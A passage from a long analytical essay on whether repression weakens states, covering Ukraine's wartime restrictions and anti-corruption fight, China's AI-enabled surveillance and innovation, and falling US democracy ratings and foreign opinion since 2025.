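Ukrainians last elected a president and parliament in 2019. The law forbids national elections under martial law, and voting would be difficult while soldiers are at the front, millions of voters are abroad and Russia could bomb polling stations. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 for similar reasons. Schäffer (2026), in *Ukraine's next election*, adds that a rushed vote could give Moscow a way to challenge the winner's legitimacy. Zelensky has offered elections if Russia accepts a complete 60-day ceasefire. In 2025 polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, most Ukrainians preferred to wait until the war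 ended. But such a long postponement also protects those in office, whatever their reasons for it.

The restrictions on television are harder to defend. In February 2022 the largest broadcasters began sharing a round-the-clock news programme, which at first reassured people and kept broadcasts going under attack. In April the authorities switched off the digital signals of three channels linked to Petro Poroshenko, the previous president and Zelensky's rival. The institute found that trust in the shared programme fell from 69 percent in May 2022 to 36 percent in February 2024. The public broadcaster left the programme that year. By then many Ukrainians got their news from the app Telegram, where Russian disinformation also spreads, so restricting television gave the government little control over information.

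Some of the government's other actions were plainly authoritarian practices. In January 2024 journalists at Bihus.info, an investigative outlet, revealed that officers of the state security service had secretly filmed them. Zelensky dismissed the head of the department responsible. In February 2025 he imposed sanctions by decree on Poroshenko, a political opponent, which froze his assets without a trial.

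### Nine days in July 2025

A law about corruption posed the most serious challenge to accountability. After the 2014 revolution, Ukraine had created an anti-corruption bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office that senior politicians could not control. Western governments and lenders had insisted on both. By the summer of 2025 the two agencies were investigating people close to the president, and in June they accused a deputy prime minister of corruption.

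On 21 July the security service searched the homes of bureau employees and arrested a detective, alleging links to Russia. The next day parliament voted, with 263 in favour, to let the prosecutor general, a political appointee, take cases away from the two agencies and give their prosecutors binding orders. Zelensky signed the law within hours and argued that the agencies needed to be free of Russian influence. The fear of Russian infiltration was reasonable, but the government could have prosecuted individual spies without giving a presidential ally control over every case.

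Protests began in Kyiv that evening and spread to other cities. They were the largest against the government since the invasion, and many of the protesters were students and veterans. Martial law allowed the authorities to ban the gatherings, but police let them continue. The European Union's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, called the law "a serious step back". On 25 July the European Commission announced that it would pay Ukraine about €3 billion of a planned €4.5 billion, because Ukraine had not completed three promised reforms. Ukraine had fallen behind on these reforms before the law passed, but the announcement showed that EU funding came with conditions.

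Zelensky had proposed a new law the day before. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none, and he signed it the same day, so the agencies were without their independence for nine days.

Two days later the agencies announced that a member of parliament from Zelensky's party, local officials and members of the National Guard had inflated the prices of drones and jamming equipment, with kickbacks of up to 30 percent. In November they revealed a much larger case at Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Contractors had allegedly paid kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent, some of them on work to protect power plants from Russian attack, and about $100 million had passed through a laundering operation. Investigators named Timur Mindich, Zelensky's former business partner, as the organiser. He left the country just before they came to search his home.

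Parliament dismissed two ministers. Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's powerful chief of staff, resigned on 28 November after investigators searched his home, though they had not charged him. In February 2026 they detained one of the dismissed ministers, Herman Halushchenko, as he tried to leave Ukraine. The Energoatom investigation was about a year old when parliament passed the July law, which would have let the prosecutor general take it over.

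### What restriction cost each side

Ukraine lost little support in Europe by postponing elections and combining television news. Donald Trump called Zelensky a "dictator without elections" in February 2025, but he also wanted a quick settlement and thought the war cost Americans too much, so the postponement was probably not his main reason for cutting aid. The July law did more harm in a few days than three years of martial law had, probably because it protected officials without helping soldiers. The damage was still limited. Trust in Zelensky fell from 65 percent of Ukrainians in June to 58 percent in early August, but it had been falling since May.

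Exposing the Energoatom scheme did not drive allies away either. Less than six weeks later, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. They may have had little choice, given the danger from Russia, but the scandal also showed them that the agencies worked.

Ukrainians used their remaining liberties to correct the error of July, with outside help. The protests and the European warnings came in the same few days, so nobody can tell which changed Zelensky's mind. A country that depends on foreign money has to listen to its donors, and a great power that made the same mistake would not face that pressure. Still, European officials could not have produced the mass protests in Kyiv, and both they and the protesters were defending independent investigators that Ukraine already had.

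Repression has reduced Russia's fighting power as well as its appeal. False reports contributed to the disaster of 2022, and the country has since lost people it needs. At least 200,000 Russians left in the first week after Putin called up reservists that September, according to Barany. Russia's digital minister estimated that year that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the country's total, were abroad. Russia planned to expand its drone forces from 87,000 people to 165,000 during 2026, but it was missing its monthly recruitment targets in the spring, and FPRI expects a shortage of technically skilled young people to remain a key constraint. Repression only partly explains the departures, since some people left to escape the draft or sanctions.

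Repression has also helped Russia to keep fighting. Putin has survived losses that would probably have brought down an elected government. Watling and colleagues found that the system of informers, house searches and torture in occupied territory kept resistance manageable. The security services themselves estimated that this system needed the cooperation of only 8 percent of the population.

It is difficult to credit Ukraine's survival to its institutions alone, because its size and foreign aid also helped. By June 2022 Ukraine had run short of ammunition and Russian guns were firing ten times as much. RUSI found that Ukraine took the initiative only after long-range weapons threatened Russian supply lines. The Kiel Institute, a German research centre, counted about €267 billion in aid to Ukraine by the end of 2024. Western governments gave it partly because Ukraine was a democracy, but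 also because they feared Russia, and they had armed many dictatorships during the Cold War for the same reason. People can also defend their country bravely without being free, as Soviet soldiers did under Stalin.

Russia also found help. Iran provided drones, North Korea sent shells and more than 10,000 soldiers, and Chinese companies sold electronic parts. None of them needed to admire Russia's government. In Europe, Finland and Sweden joined NATO after long staying out of military alliances. They were reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and had lived near a repressive Russia for years without joining.

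## China: advanced technology under one-party rule

False reports and the loss of skilled people have weakened Russia. China is at least as repressive, but it has become the main technological competitor of the United States. The Communist Party allows no opposition, controls the courts and censors the press, yet Chinese engineers have landed a rover on Mars and Chinese companies lead the world in electric cars and batteries. These achievements are hard to reconcile with the view that repression makes a state weak.

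### Why many observers expected China to stall

In the 1990s many observers thought that China could grow quickly by building factories and adopting foreign technology, but that it could not innovate and so would not become rich. The political scientist Jennifer Lind sets out their reasons in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). Autocrats tend to spend public money on jobs and favours for their supporters. Corrupt officials steal funds meant for schools and laboratories. Investors hold back when a ruler can seize a company or manipulate the currency, and inventors need a free exchange of ideas that an insecure ruler tries to prevent. Rulers must therefore choose between stagnation under tight control and the risk of losing power if they loosen it, which Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma.

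China under Mao Zedong fitted this prediction well. His campaigns persecuted scientists and closed schools and universities. Deng Xiaoping, who took power in 1978, put science at the centre of his economic programme and allowed private business. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) gives the example of Wan Runnan, an engineer who led the founding of Stone, the country's first private computer company, in 1984. Stone soon overtook the state's efforts to write software for Chinese characters. In 1989 Wan supported the Tiananmen protests and had to flee abroad.

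Lind calls this mixture smart authoritarianism, meaning rule that loosens control enough to allow innovation without opening political power to competition. The government trained a large skilled workforce, kept the economy stable enough to reassure investors, and brought in foreign companies whose technology Chinese firms could learn. It let students and scientists travel, and gave private firms and universities some freedom under party supervision. Censorship also became subtler, with officials often slowing access to unwelcome information or burying it under other material instead of banning it. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

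This account explains why the old prediction failed, but it gives little support to repression. Liberal states have more of most of the causes it lists, such as private firms, foreign travel and the exchange of ideas. China's success shows that a country can have much of this without elections or independent courts. If only the autocracies that innovate count as smart, Lind's idea also becomes as hard to refute as the claim about "well-functioning" democracies. A better test is what happens when such a state tightens its control again, as China has under Xi Jinping, its leader since 2012.

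China's size also matters. It has four times America's population, though its output per head, at market prices, is only about a sixth as high. Sceptics point to its ageing population, its debts and its weak productivity growth. Lind accepts that they may be right, but notes that the Soviet economy never reached half the size of America's, while China's is already as large as America's by some measures.

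### How police contracts helped AI companies

Repression may even have promoted some kinds of innovation. The best evidence comes from the market for facial recognition, which Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to 7,837 facial-recognition companies and to official records of the software each company released. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

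They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more of this technology. They compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself at other times, and adjusted for nationwide changes. When a prefecture had about 18 more events than usual in a quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

Something else, such as rapid local growth, could have raised both unrest and police spending. The researchers therefore used the weather, which can influence whether people gather but has no obvious connection with police budgets. On days with unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict where else it will occur. Police also bought more after unrest that the weather had predicted. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large as in the simpler comparison, but it depended on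 how the software randomly divided the data. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was only about a fifth larger than in the simpler comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police buy most where unrest is common. Beraja and colleagues compared unrest under similar weather in prefectures with more and less of the technology. Weather that normally brings people out to protest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought substantially more facial recognition (one standard deviation more), and about half the effect where they had also bought cameras to go with it. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect efficient local government.

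The simplest version of this estimate is not quite statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level, though versions with more adjustments are. The data on unrest also come from news reports, and police who control a city well may keep its protests from being reported. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive events.

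The companies benefited too. Within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture prone to unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49 percent. About half were for commercial customers. Police data are a likely reason, because a company can use them to improve algorithms it also sells elsewhere. David Yang, one of the researchers, explained in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that a shop trying to recognise returning customers needs much the same software as a police department.

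Companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places with unrest gained much less. But when the researchers adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the advantage of a police contract fell from about ten products to four, and in one version it could not be distinguished from zero. They consider this adjustment too severe, because a contract helps a company partly through the money it brings.

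The study covers a single field, and Beraja and colleagues could not tell whether facial recognition drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. They do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation. They counted new products, most of which are not scientific breakthroughs. A democracy can help its companies by buying from them, as the United States did with microchips for its missiles, but it would find it much harder to give them footage of a whole population. According to *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, the Party has since used the same method for censorship, with markets that encourage private companies to develop new censorship tools.

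### What surveillance cannot tell a ruler

If ten people in a city of one million are a real threat to the government, a computer system that classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use an example like this in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to explain what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The police waste their time and anger thousands of people if they pursue every alert, but they miss real opponents if they raise the threshold for an alert.

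Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can remove this problem. They are right that the trade-off would remain, but greater accuracy would make it less serious. A system that was right 99.99 percent of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people, and officers could check those by hand. Chinese police are already giving AI more of their work. Weber (2026), in *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China*, describes language models taking over coordination that officers used to do from command centres. Surveillance can also be useful without prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people the police already suspect, which may be enough to discourage a local protest.

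They are more persuasive about what rulers fail to learn. People who fear punishment pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A government that measures obedience may therefore mistake fear for support. Local officials, whose careers depend on keeping order, have reason to hide trouble from Beijing, and software that processes their reports makes false figures look precise. Russia's security services misled their superiors about Ukraine, and AI using the same reports would not have corrected them.

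Self-censorship also makes censorship harder to automate. The more a state represses speech, the less useful material it has for training software to recognise dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, adds that Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and code words, so human censors still judge the doubtful cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, looks for weaknesses in the system but calls them only a "sliver of hope". A state can partly get around the data problem by collecting posts from freer countries, which Yang (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, treats as an advantage for autocracies. Law doubts that this helps much, because people abroad use different slang.

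China's pandemic controls show how such a system can fail. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them protesting about a run on their banks. That November, after nearly three years of lockdowns, protests broke out in many cities. Some people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to ban. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls.

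Anastasopoulos and Lian see this sudden reversal as a sign of a brittle system, while Lind cites the same events as evidence that the Party can adapt. Both are partly right. The Party stayed in power, and police used phone data to find some of the protesters. But the Party had kept up an unpopular policy until people risked arrest to oppose it, and then dropped it in midwinter, when many old people were not fully vaccinated. A study in JAMA Network Open estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths in the next two months. More open debate might have led to an earlier, better-prepared exit.

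Watching the population is also expensive. A Taiwanese defence institute, cited by Law, estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, 12 percent more than its official military budget, though any such figure includes some ordinary policing. The state must also pay people to act on what the cameras record. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that these enforcers can shirk, disobey or defect.

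### How far behind is Chinese AI?

The best Chinese language models are a few months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each model, it found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

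These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the difference between the two countries only indirectly. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so Ergo's low position does not mean that American AI is weak. Companies in either country may also have stronger unreleased models.

The gap also changes with every release. On another index from the same testing company, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026). At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, against 58 for the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, after new American releases, it was 11 to 12 points behind (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

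An average is therefore more informative than any single date. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. But developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Even a gap of eight to ten months is small for a country that many people once thought would be unable to innovate.

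### Chips, money or politics

The Chinese political system may have little to do with the remaining gap in AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, although it has changed the rules several times. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. Chinese companies lead in electric cars and batteries, which do not depend on these chips. If one-party rule were the main obstacle, Chinese companies should have struggled in those industries too.

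This comparison does not settle the question, because a language model, unlike a car, can discuss politically sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to follow the Party's line, and companies have to work to ensure that they do. Even so, Kimi ranks first among open models. The French company Mistral can buy American chips and operates under a free press and independent courts, but none of its open-weight models ranks as high.

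American companies offer another explanation for China's progress. They accuse Chinese competitors of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot replies that its gains came from its own designs. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro proves this because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences, but the evidence is weaker than that because the defences may be imperfect. If copying did help, the small gap shows that China can follow quickly, but not that it could lead.

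The United States also attracts far more private investment in AI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, it received $109 billion in 2024 and China received $9 billion, though the Chinese state also invests heavily. Some of that gap may be political, because private investors had recently seen that the Party could harm a successful company.

### The crackdown on technology companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later they stopped his finance company, Ant Group, from selling more than $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months.

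Over the next two years the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, removed the taxi company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

There were good reasons for some of these measures. Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses in a crisis. American and European regulators were also pursuing large technology companies, but those companies could criticise the regulators in public and challenge them in court. Silencing a critic is an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense, whatever the merits of the rules Ma criticised.

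Investors held back, as lenders had with the Stuart kings. The data company IT Juzi counted more than 51,000 new Chinese start-ups in 2018 and only about 1,200 in 2023. The 2023 figure is probably too low, because young companies often enter such databases late. The pandemic, a property slump and American limits on investment in China also contributed to the decline. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with business leaders, including Ma, to show that they were welcome again. But he could not credibly commit to this, because no court or parliament could punish him for changing his mind.

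The crackdown did not prevent China's later success in AI. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023. DeepSeek's founder paid for it through his investment fund, so it did not need nervous outside investors. The crackdown may even have helped, by pushing engineers from shopping apps and games into fields the government favoured. The harm it did is harder to see, because nobody can count the companies that people decided not to start.

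Success has brought new restrictions on China's AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. The government has reason to fear that they might reveal secrets or take jobs abroad. Yet foreign travel is one of the freedoms that Lind credits for China's rise. A Chinese scientist in California who is thinking of going home must now consider whether they could leave again. Any effect on research will take years to appear, and may be hidden by American policies that push such scientists to leave the United States.

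### Purges at the top of the army

In October 2022 Xi chose six officers to sit with him on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. By the end of January 2026 the Party had expelled three of them and placed two more under investigation, including the most senior general, Zhang Youxia. Only Zhang Shengmin, who was in charge of discipline, remained.

The usual charge is corruption, and there is good evidence that it was widespread. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and silos with lids that did not open properly. Removing officers who allowed this, or who had paid for their promotions, could produce a better army. But the army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli, of undermining Xi's authority. Both had fought in the border conflict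 with Vietnam, and few other serving officers have seen combat.

As with Saddam Hussein's army, the effect of the purges will depend on whether Xi chooses replacements for competence or for loyalty. If he chooses loyalty, or if officers conclude that independent judgement is dangerous, the army will fight worse than its equipment suggests. Even purges that target real corruption leave posts empty and make commanders cautious. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that corruption may have set back China's 2027 goals for military modernisation.

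The army has kept operating despite the purges. It held large exercises around Taiwan in December 2025, two months after the Party expelled a vice-chairman of the commission. China also has more warships than any other country. But exercises only test whether forces can carry out a plan, and Russia's army failed when its plan did not work. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so neither Xi nor his enemies can know how good his commanders are. The purges could make him delay an attack on Taiwan, or they could remove the people who would have told him it would fail.

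### Where the costs fall

Tight control in China has done little harm to engineering that the Party wants and does not fear, but more harm where people need to read and speak freely. When the government blocked many more foreign websites in 2014, Chinese internet companies gained customers and data that would otherwise have gone to foreign rivals. The quality of academic research fell, and it fell by about a tenth more in the disciplines that rely most on reading other people's work.

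Repression's most serious harms to the state appear in emergencies, when a ruler needs accurate information or officers who can think for themselves. These harms may stay hidden for decades, and they may never matter much if no emergency comes. China is therefore strong evidence against the claim that repression soon weakens a state, but it does little to show that a state can repress people indefinitely without being weakened.

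China is also a poor model for a liberal state. Its rise depended on mass education, private business and a capable civil service, and most of it came after the Party loosened its control. A liberal government can copy China's censorship and surveillance much faster than it can train engineers. Bequelin finds it fanciful that other countries could reproduce the Chinese model, because the bureaucracy behind it has roots that go back some three thousand years. Police data did help Chinese companies in facial recognition, and a democracy that refuses to watch its people on that scale gives up that gain.

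## The United States since 2025: democracy ratings and opinion abroad

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, organisations that rate democracies have lowered the United States' scores, and its popularity abroad has fallen steeply. Because the country still has the world's most powerful armed forces and, at market prices, the largest economy, it offers a fairly direct test of whether authoritarian practices reduce a state's appeal. But Trump changed foreign policy at the same time, which could also explain the fall in popularity. He raised tariffs on allies, pressed Denmark to give up Greenland and, in February 2026, went to war with Iran alongside Israel.

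### What the ratings found

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates liberal democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Its index covers elections and the limits that legislatures, courts and civil rights place on the winners. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025) used data up to the end of 2024 and still counted the United States as a democracy, but warned that the new administration's actions amounted to "an ongoing attempt steering towards democratic breakdown".

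A year later the American score had fallen from 0.75 to 0.57 and the country's rank from 20th to 51st of 179, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem's steering committee calculated that only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

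Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100, was much less critical. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered the United States from 84 to 81 but still rates it Free. Among Free countries, only Bulgaria lost as many points that year. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), the United States has lost 12 points in two decades, under presidents of both parties, while China's score remained at 9.

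V-Dem's score therefore fell by almost a quarter and Freedom House's by less than 4 percent. Part of the difference comes from the scales. Freedom House scores each of 25 questions in whole points from 0 to 4, and the United States lost one point on each of three: whether elected officials determine policy, whether safeguards against corruption work, and whether people can speak without fear of reprisal. V-Dem's index gives more weight to limits on the president, the area that changed most.

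| Part of V-Dem's index | Score in 2023 or 2024 | Score in 2025 | Practices behind the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set by the legislature | 0.86 | 0.61 | Congress seldom investigated the president, who withheld money it had voted |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 | Threats to broadcasters, lawsuits against newspapers, funding used to pressure universities |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 | Deportations without due process, less enforcement of civil rights law |
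| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 | Defiance of some court orders, attacks on judges |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 | Pressure on organisations that opposed the government |

Much of this happened in the open, by executive orders that opponents could challenge in court, so not all of it fits Glasius's definition of an authoritarian practice, but some of it clearly does. Trump removed 18 inspectors general, the officials who audit government departments, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. He dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published disappointing employment figures. The White House barred the Associated Press from presidential events because it kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". The government revoked hundreds of visas, some because the holders had made nonviolent comments about Gaza or the murdered activist Charlie Kirk.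 It also put pressure on private firms, including law firms that had represented Trump's opponents and, in 2026, the AI company Anthropic.

### Critics of expert scoring

Most of V-Dem's indicators are expert judgements. Typically, five or more specialists on a country score each indicator separately, often on a scale from 0 to 4, and a statistical model combines their answers. The American score for oversight of the executive by bodies outside Congress, for instance, fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. V-Dem also publishes a margin of uncertainty, which for the United States in 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62. Even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score of 0.75.

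The margin does not account for an error that all the specialists share. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, compared expert scores with facts anyone can check, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence in those facts of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier, perhaps because of alarming news coverage, or that leaders might have found subtler ways to undermine democracy. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* tested the first idea with surveys of scholars about the United States and found that those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. That makes it unlikely that V-Dem picks unusually gloomy scholars, but scholars as a group could still be too pessimistic. A later article in the exchange, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, accepts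 that both explanations may be partly true.

This debate began before Trump's second term, and many relevant facts from 2025 can be counted. Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The House of Representatives did not meet for 54 days. These facts support the experts' judgment about the direction of change, though they cannot show whether 0.57 is the right number.

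In *American Backsliding?*, the political scientist Miles Williams traces V-Dem's low score for American democracy mainly to how V-Dem rates Congress, and points out that every such measure rests on assumptions about what counts as democracy. Republicans controlled both houses in 2025, and a majority that agrees with the president has less reason to investigate him. V-Dem's score does not show how far Congress stayed silent out of agreement rather than fear. But earlier presidents also had majorities in Congress, and the score never fell so far under them.

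Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, a partisan commentary, accuses both V-Dem and Freedom House of political bias. It quotes V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, who told American radio that developments in the United States "are moving towards dictatorship". Lindberg also edited the 2026 report, whose commentary is less careful than its data. For example, the report accuses the administration of filing impeachment resolutions against judges, which only members of the House can do. Freedom House takes no government money for its ratings, but American aid cuts affected the organisation, as HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* discloses. These are good reasons to rely more on the scores and documented practices than on the commentary.

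### The administration's case

Trump's supporters reply that he is doing what voters elected him to do. He won the 2024 election by 49.8 to 48.3 percent, and almost everyone accepted the result. In February 2025 he ordered independent regulatory agencies to submit their important rules to the White House. He argued in the order that officials who use executive power should answer to the president and, through him, to the people. On this view, a civil service that an elected president cannot direct is unaccountable, and a rating that treats its independence as democratic is wrong.

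This is a serious argument, and the Supreme Court accepted part of it when it let Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It works best for agencies that make policy and badly for inspectors general, who report to Congress as well as to the president and whose job is to find out what the executive would rather hide. A president who cites his election as grounds for refusing to spend money Congress has approved is also overriding a body that voters elected.

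The administration said its pressure on universities was a response to the harassment of Jewish students after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and that the visa checks were meant to guard against terrorism. Both problems were real, but a federal court found that the government had unfairly targeted foreigners for their speech, and several universities also won in court.

At a security conference in Munich in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance told European leaders that the threat he worried about most was Europe's own retreat from free speech. His examples included Romania, whose constitutional court had annulled a presidential election, and a British man convicted after praying silently near an abortion clinic.

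V-Dem's data partly support Vance. Nord and colleagues call the Romanian court's decision unprecedented, although it followed accusations of Russian interference. They also list Britain among the countries that have begun to move away from democracy, with declining academic freedom and more self-censorship in the media. But the American fall in 2025 was on a very different scale, about three times as large as the next largest in the world.

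American institutions have also resisted. Trump abandoned plans to station troops in Chicago and Portland after courts ruled against him, and millions of people joined protests. V-Dem scores election quality only in election years, so its 2025 figures still use the scores for the 2024 election. Its 2026 figures will include the November midterm elections.

### China overtakes the United States

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of these countries. The United States led in six, including India, Japan and South Korea. Opinion changed quickly, according to the median result in the 20 countries where Pew has asked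 the same question every year since 2023.

| Favourable opinion (median of 20 countries) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |

The Democracy Perception Index, the annual survey that put the United States below Russia in May 2026, covers more countries and shows a similarly sharp drop. Its net rating of the United States, the share of positive opinions minus the share of negative ones, fell from +22 percent in 2024 to −5 percent in 2025 and −16 percent in 2026.

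Pew also asked whether each government respects the personal freedoms of its people, which is closer to what the ratings measure. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39 percent said the American government does and 56 percent said it does not. In Sweden, the share who said yes fell from 61 percent in 2021 to 27 percent, and in South Korea it fell from 76 to 51 percent. China did worse overall, with a median of 26 percent saying its government respects personal freedoms.

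### Domestic rule or foreign policy?

Dislike of a country's foreign policy can lower the marks people give it on everything else, so these answers may not show that people abroad noticed what V-Dem's experts noticed. In Mexico, 35 percent believed that China respects its people's freedoms, and only 20 percent believed it of the United States. Malaysians and Indonesians also rated China higher. China jails people for opposing its ruling party, so the answers from these three countries can hardly be a judgement on how China and the United States treat their citizens.

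Other questions in the same survey point to foreign policy. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight issues. A median of 14 percent approved of Trump's handling of Greenland, 18 percent of his tariffs and 20 percent of his policy on Iran. Approval was higher, at 28 percent, for immigration, the only largely domestic issue on the list. Pew did not ask about Congress, the courts or the press, so the survey does not show how many people abroad knew or cared about them.

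The war with Iran began just as the interviews did, which allowed a rough test of its effect. Pew Research Center's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) compares earlier interviews with later ones, adjusting for age, sex, education and, where possible, political views. Opinion of the United States worsened between the two in eight countries, including Greece, India, Italy and South Korea. It did not change significantly in Germany or Spain, where it was already low.

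Energy prices also rose during those weeks, so some people may have blamed Washington more for higher energy bills than for the bombing. The war can explain only part of the decline, because the 20-country median had already fallen by ten points before the war began, four of them while Joe Biden was president.

A weaker Congress does not explain why opinion changed differently across countries and groups, because American government at home was the same for all of them. The share of Mexicans with a favourable opinion of the United States rose from 29 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026. In Nigeria, confidence in Trump rose by 6 percentage points among Christians and fell by 41 points among Muslims.

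Germans' faith in American freedom has fallen sharply twice, but their goodwill towards the United States fell far more the second time. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013, the share of Germans who thought Washington respected its people's freedoms fell by 23 points within a year, while favourable opinion of the country fell by only two. Between 2021 and 2026 the first figure fell by 28 points, from 62 to 34 percent, and favourable opinion fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 27 percent. Barack Obama's popularity in Germany probably limited the earlier loss of goodwill, but tariffs and threats to a neighbour are the more obvious difference.

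The studies of the 2022 abortion ruling and of news about American backsliding found that domestic government has some effect of its own on opinion abroad. But they tested single pieces of news, so their results cannot be scaled up to account for a fall of 22 points. Foreign policy probably explains most of that fall, and no survey has measured how much domestic government added.

### Did allies behave differently?

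With one clear exception, governments' actions since 2025 mostly fit the survey experiments, which found that backsliding did little to reduce willingness to cooperate.

Intelligence sharing is the exception. In October 2025 the heads of the Netherlands' two intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they gave the Americans and sometimes no longer shared information. They said they were watching for human rights violations and the politicisation of intelligence. An ally therefore withheld something valuable partly because of how the United States was governed, as the argument against imitation predicts. The public cannot tell how much was withheld or whether it mattered.

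Arms purchases are harder to interpret. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, citing price and delivery time. A month later it announced that it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters, although it had more reason than any other ally to resent Washington. The European Union's new €150 billion fund for defence loans generally requires at least 65 percent of a weapon's components, by cost, to come from Europe. If the rule lasts, American companies will lose sales, but European governments already wanted their own arms industry before 2025. NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence-related spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, as Trump had demanded.

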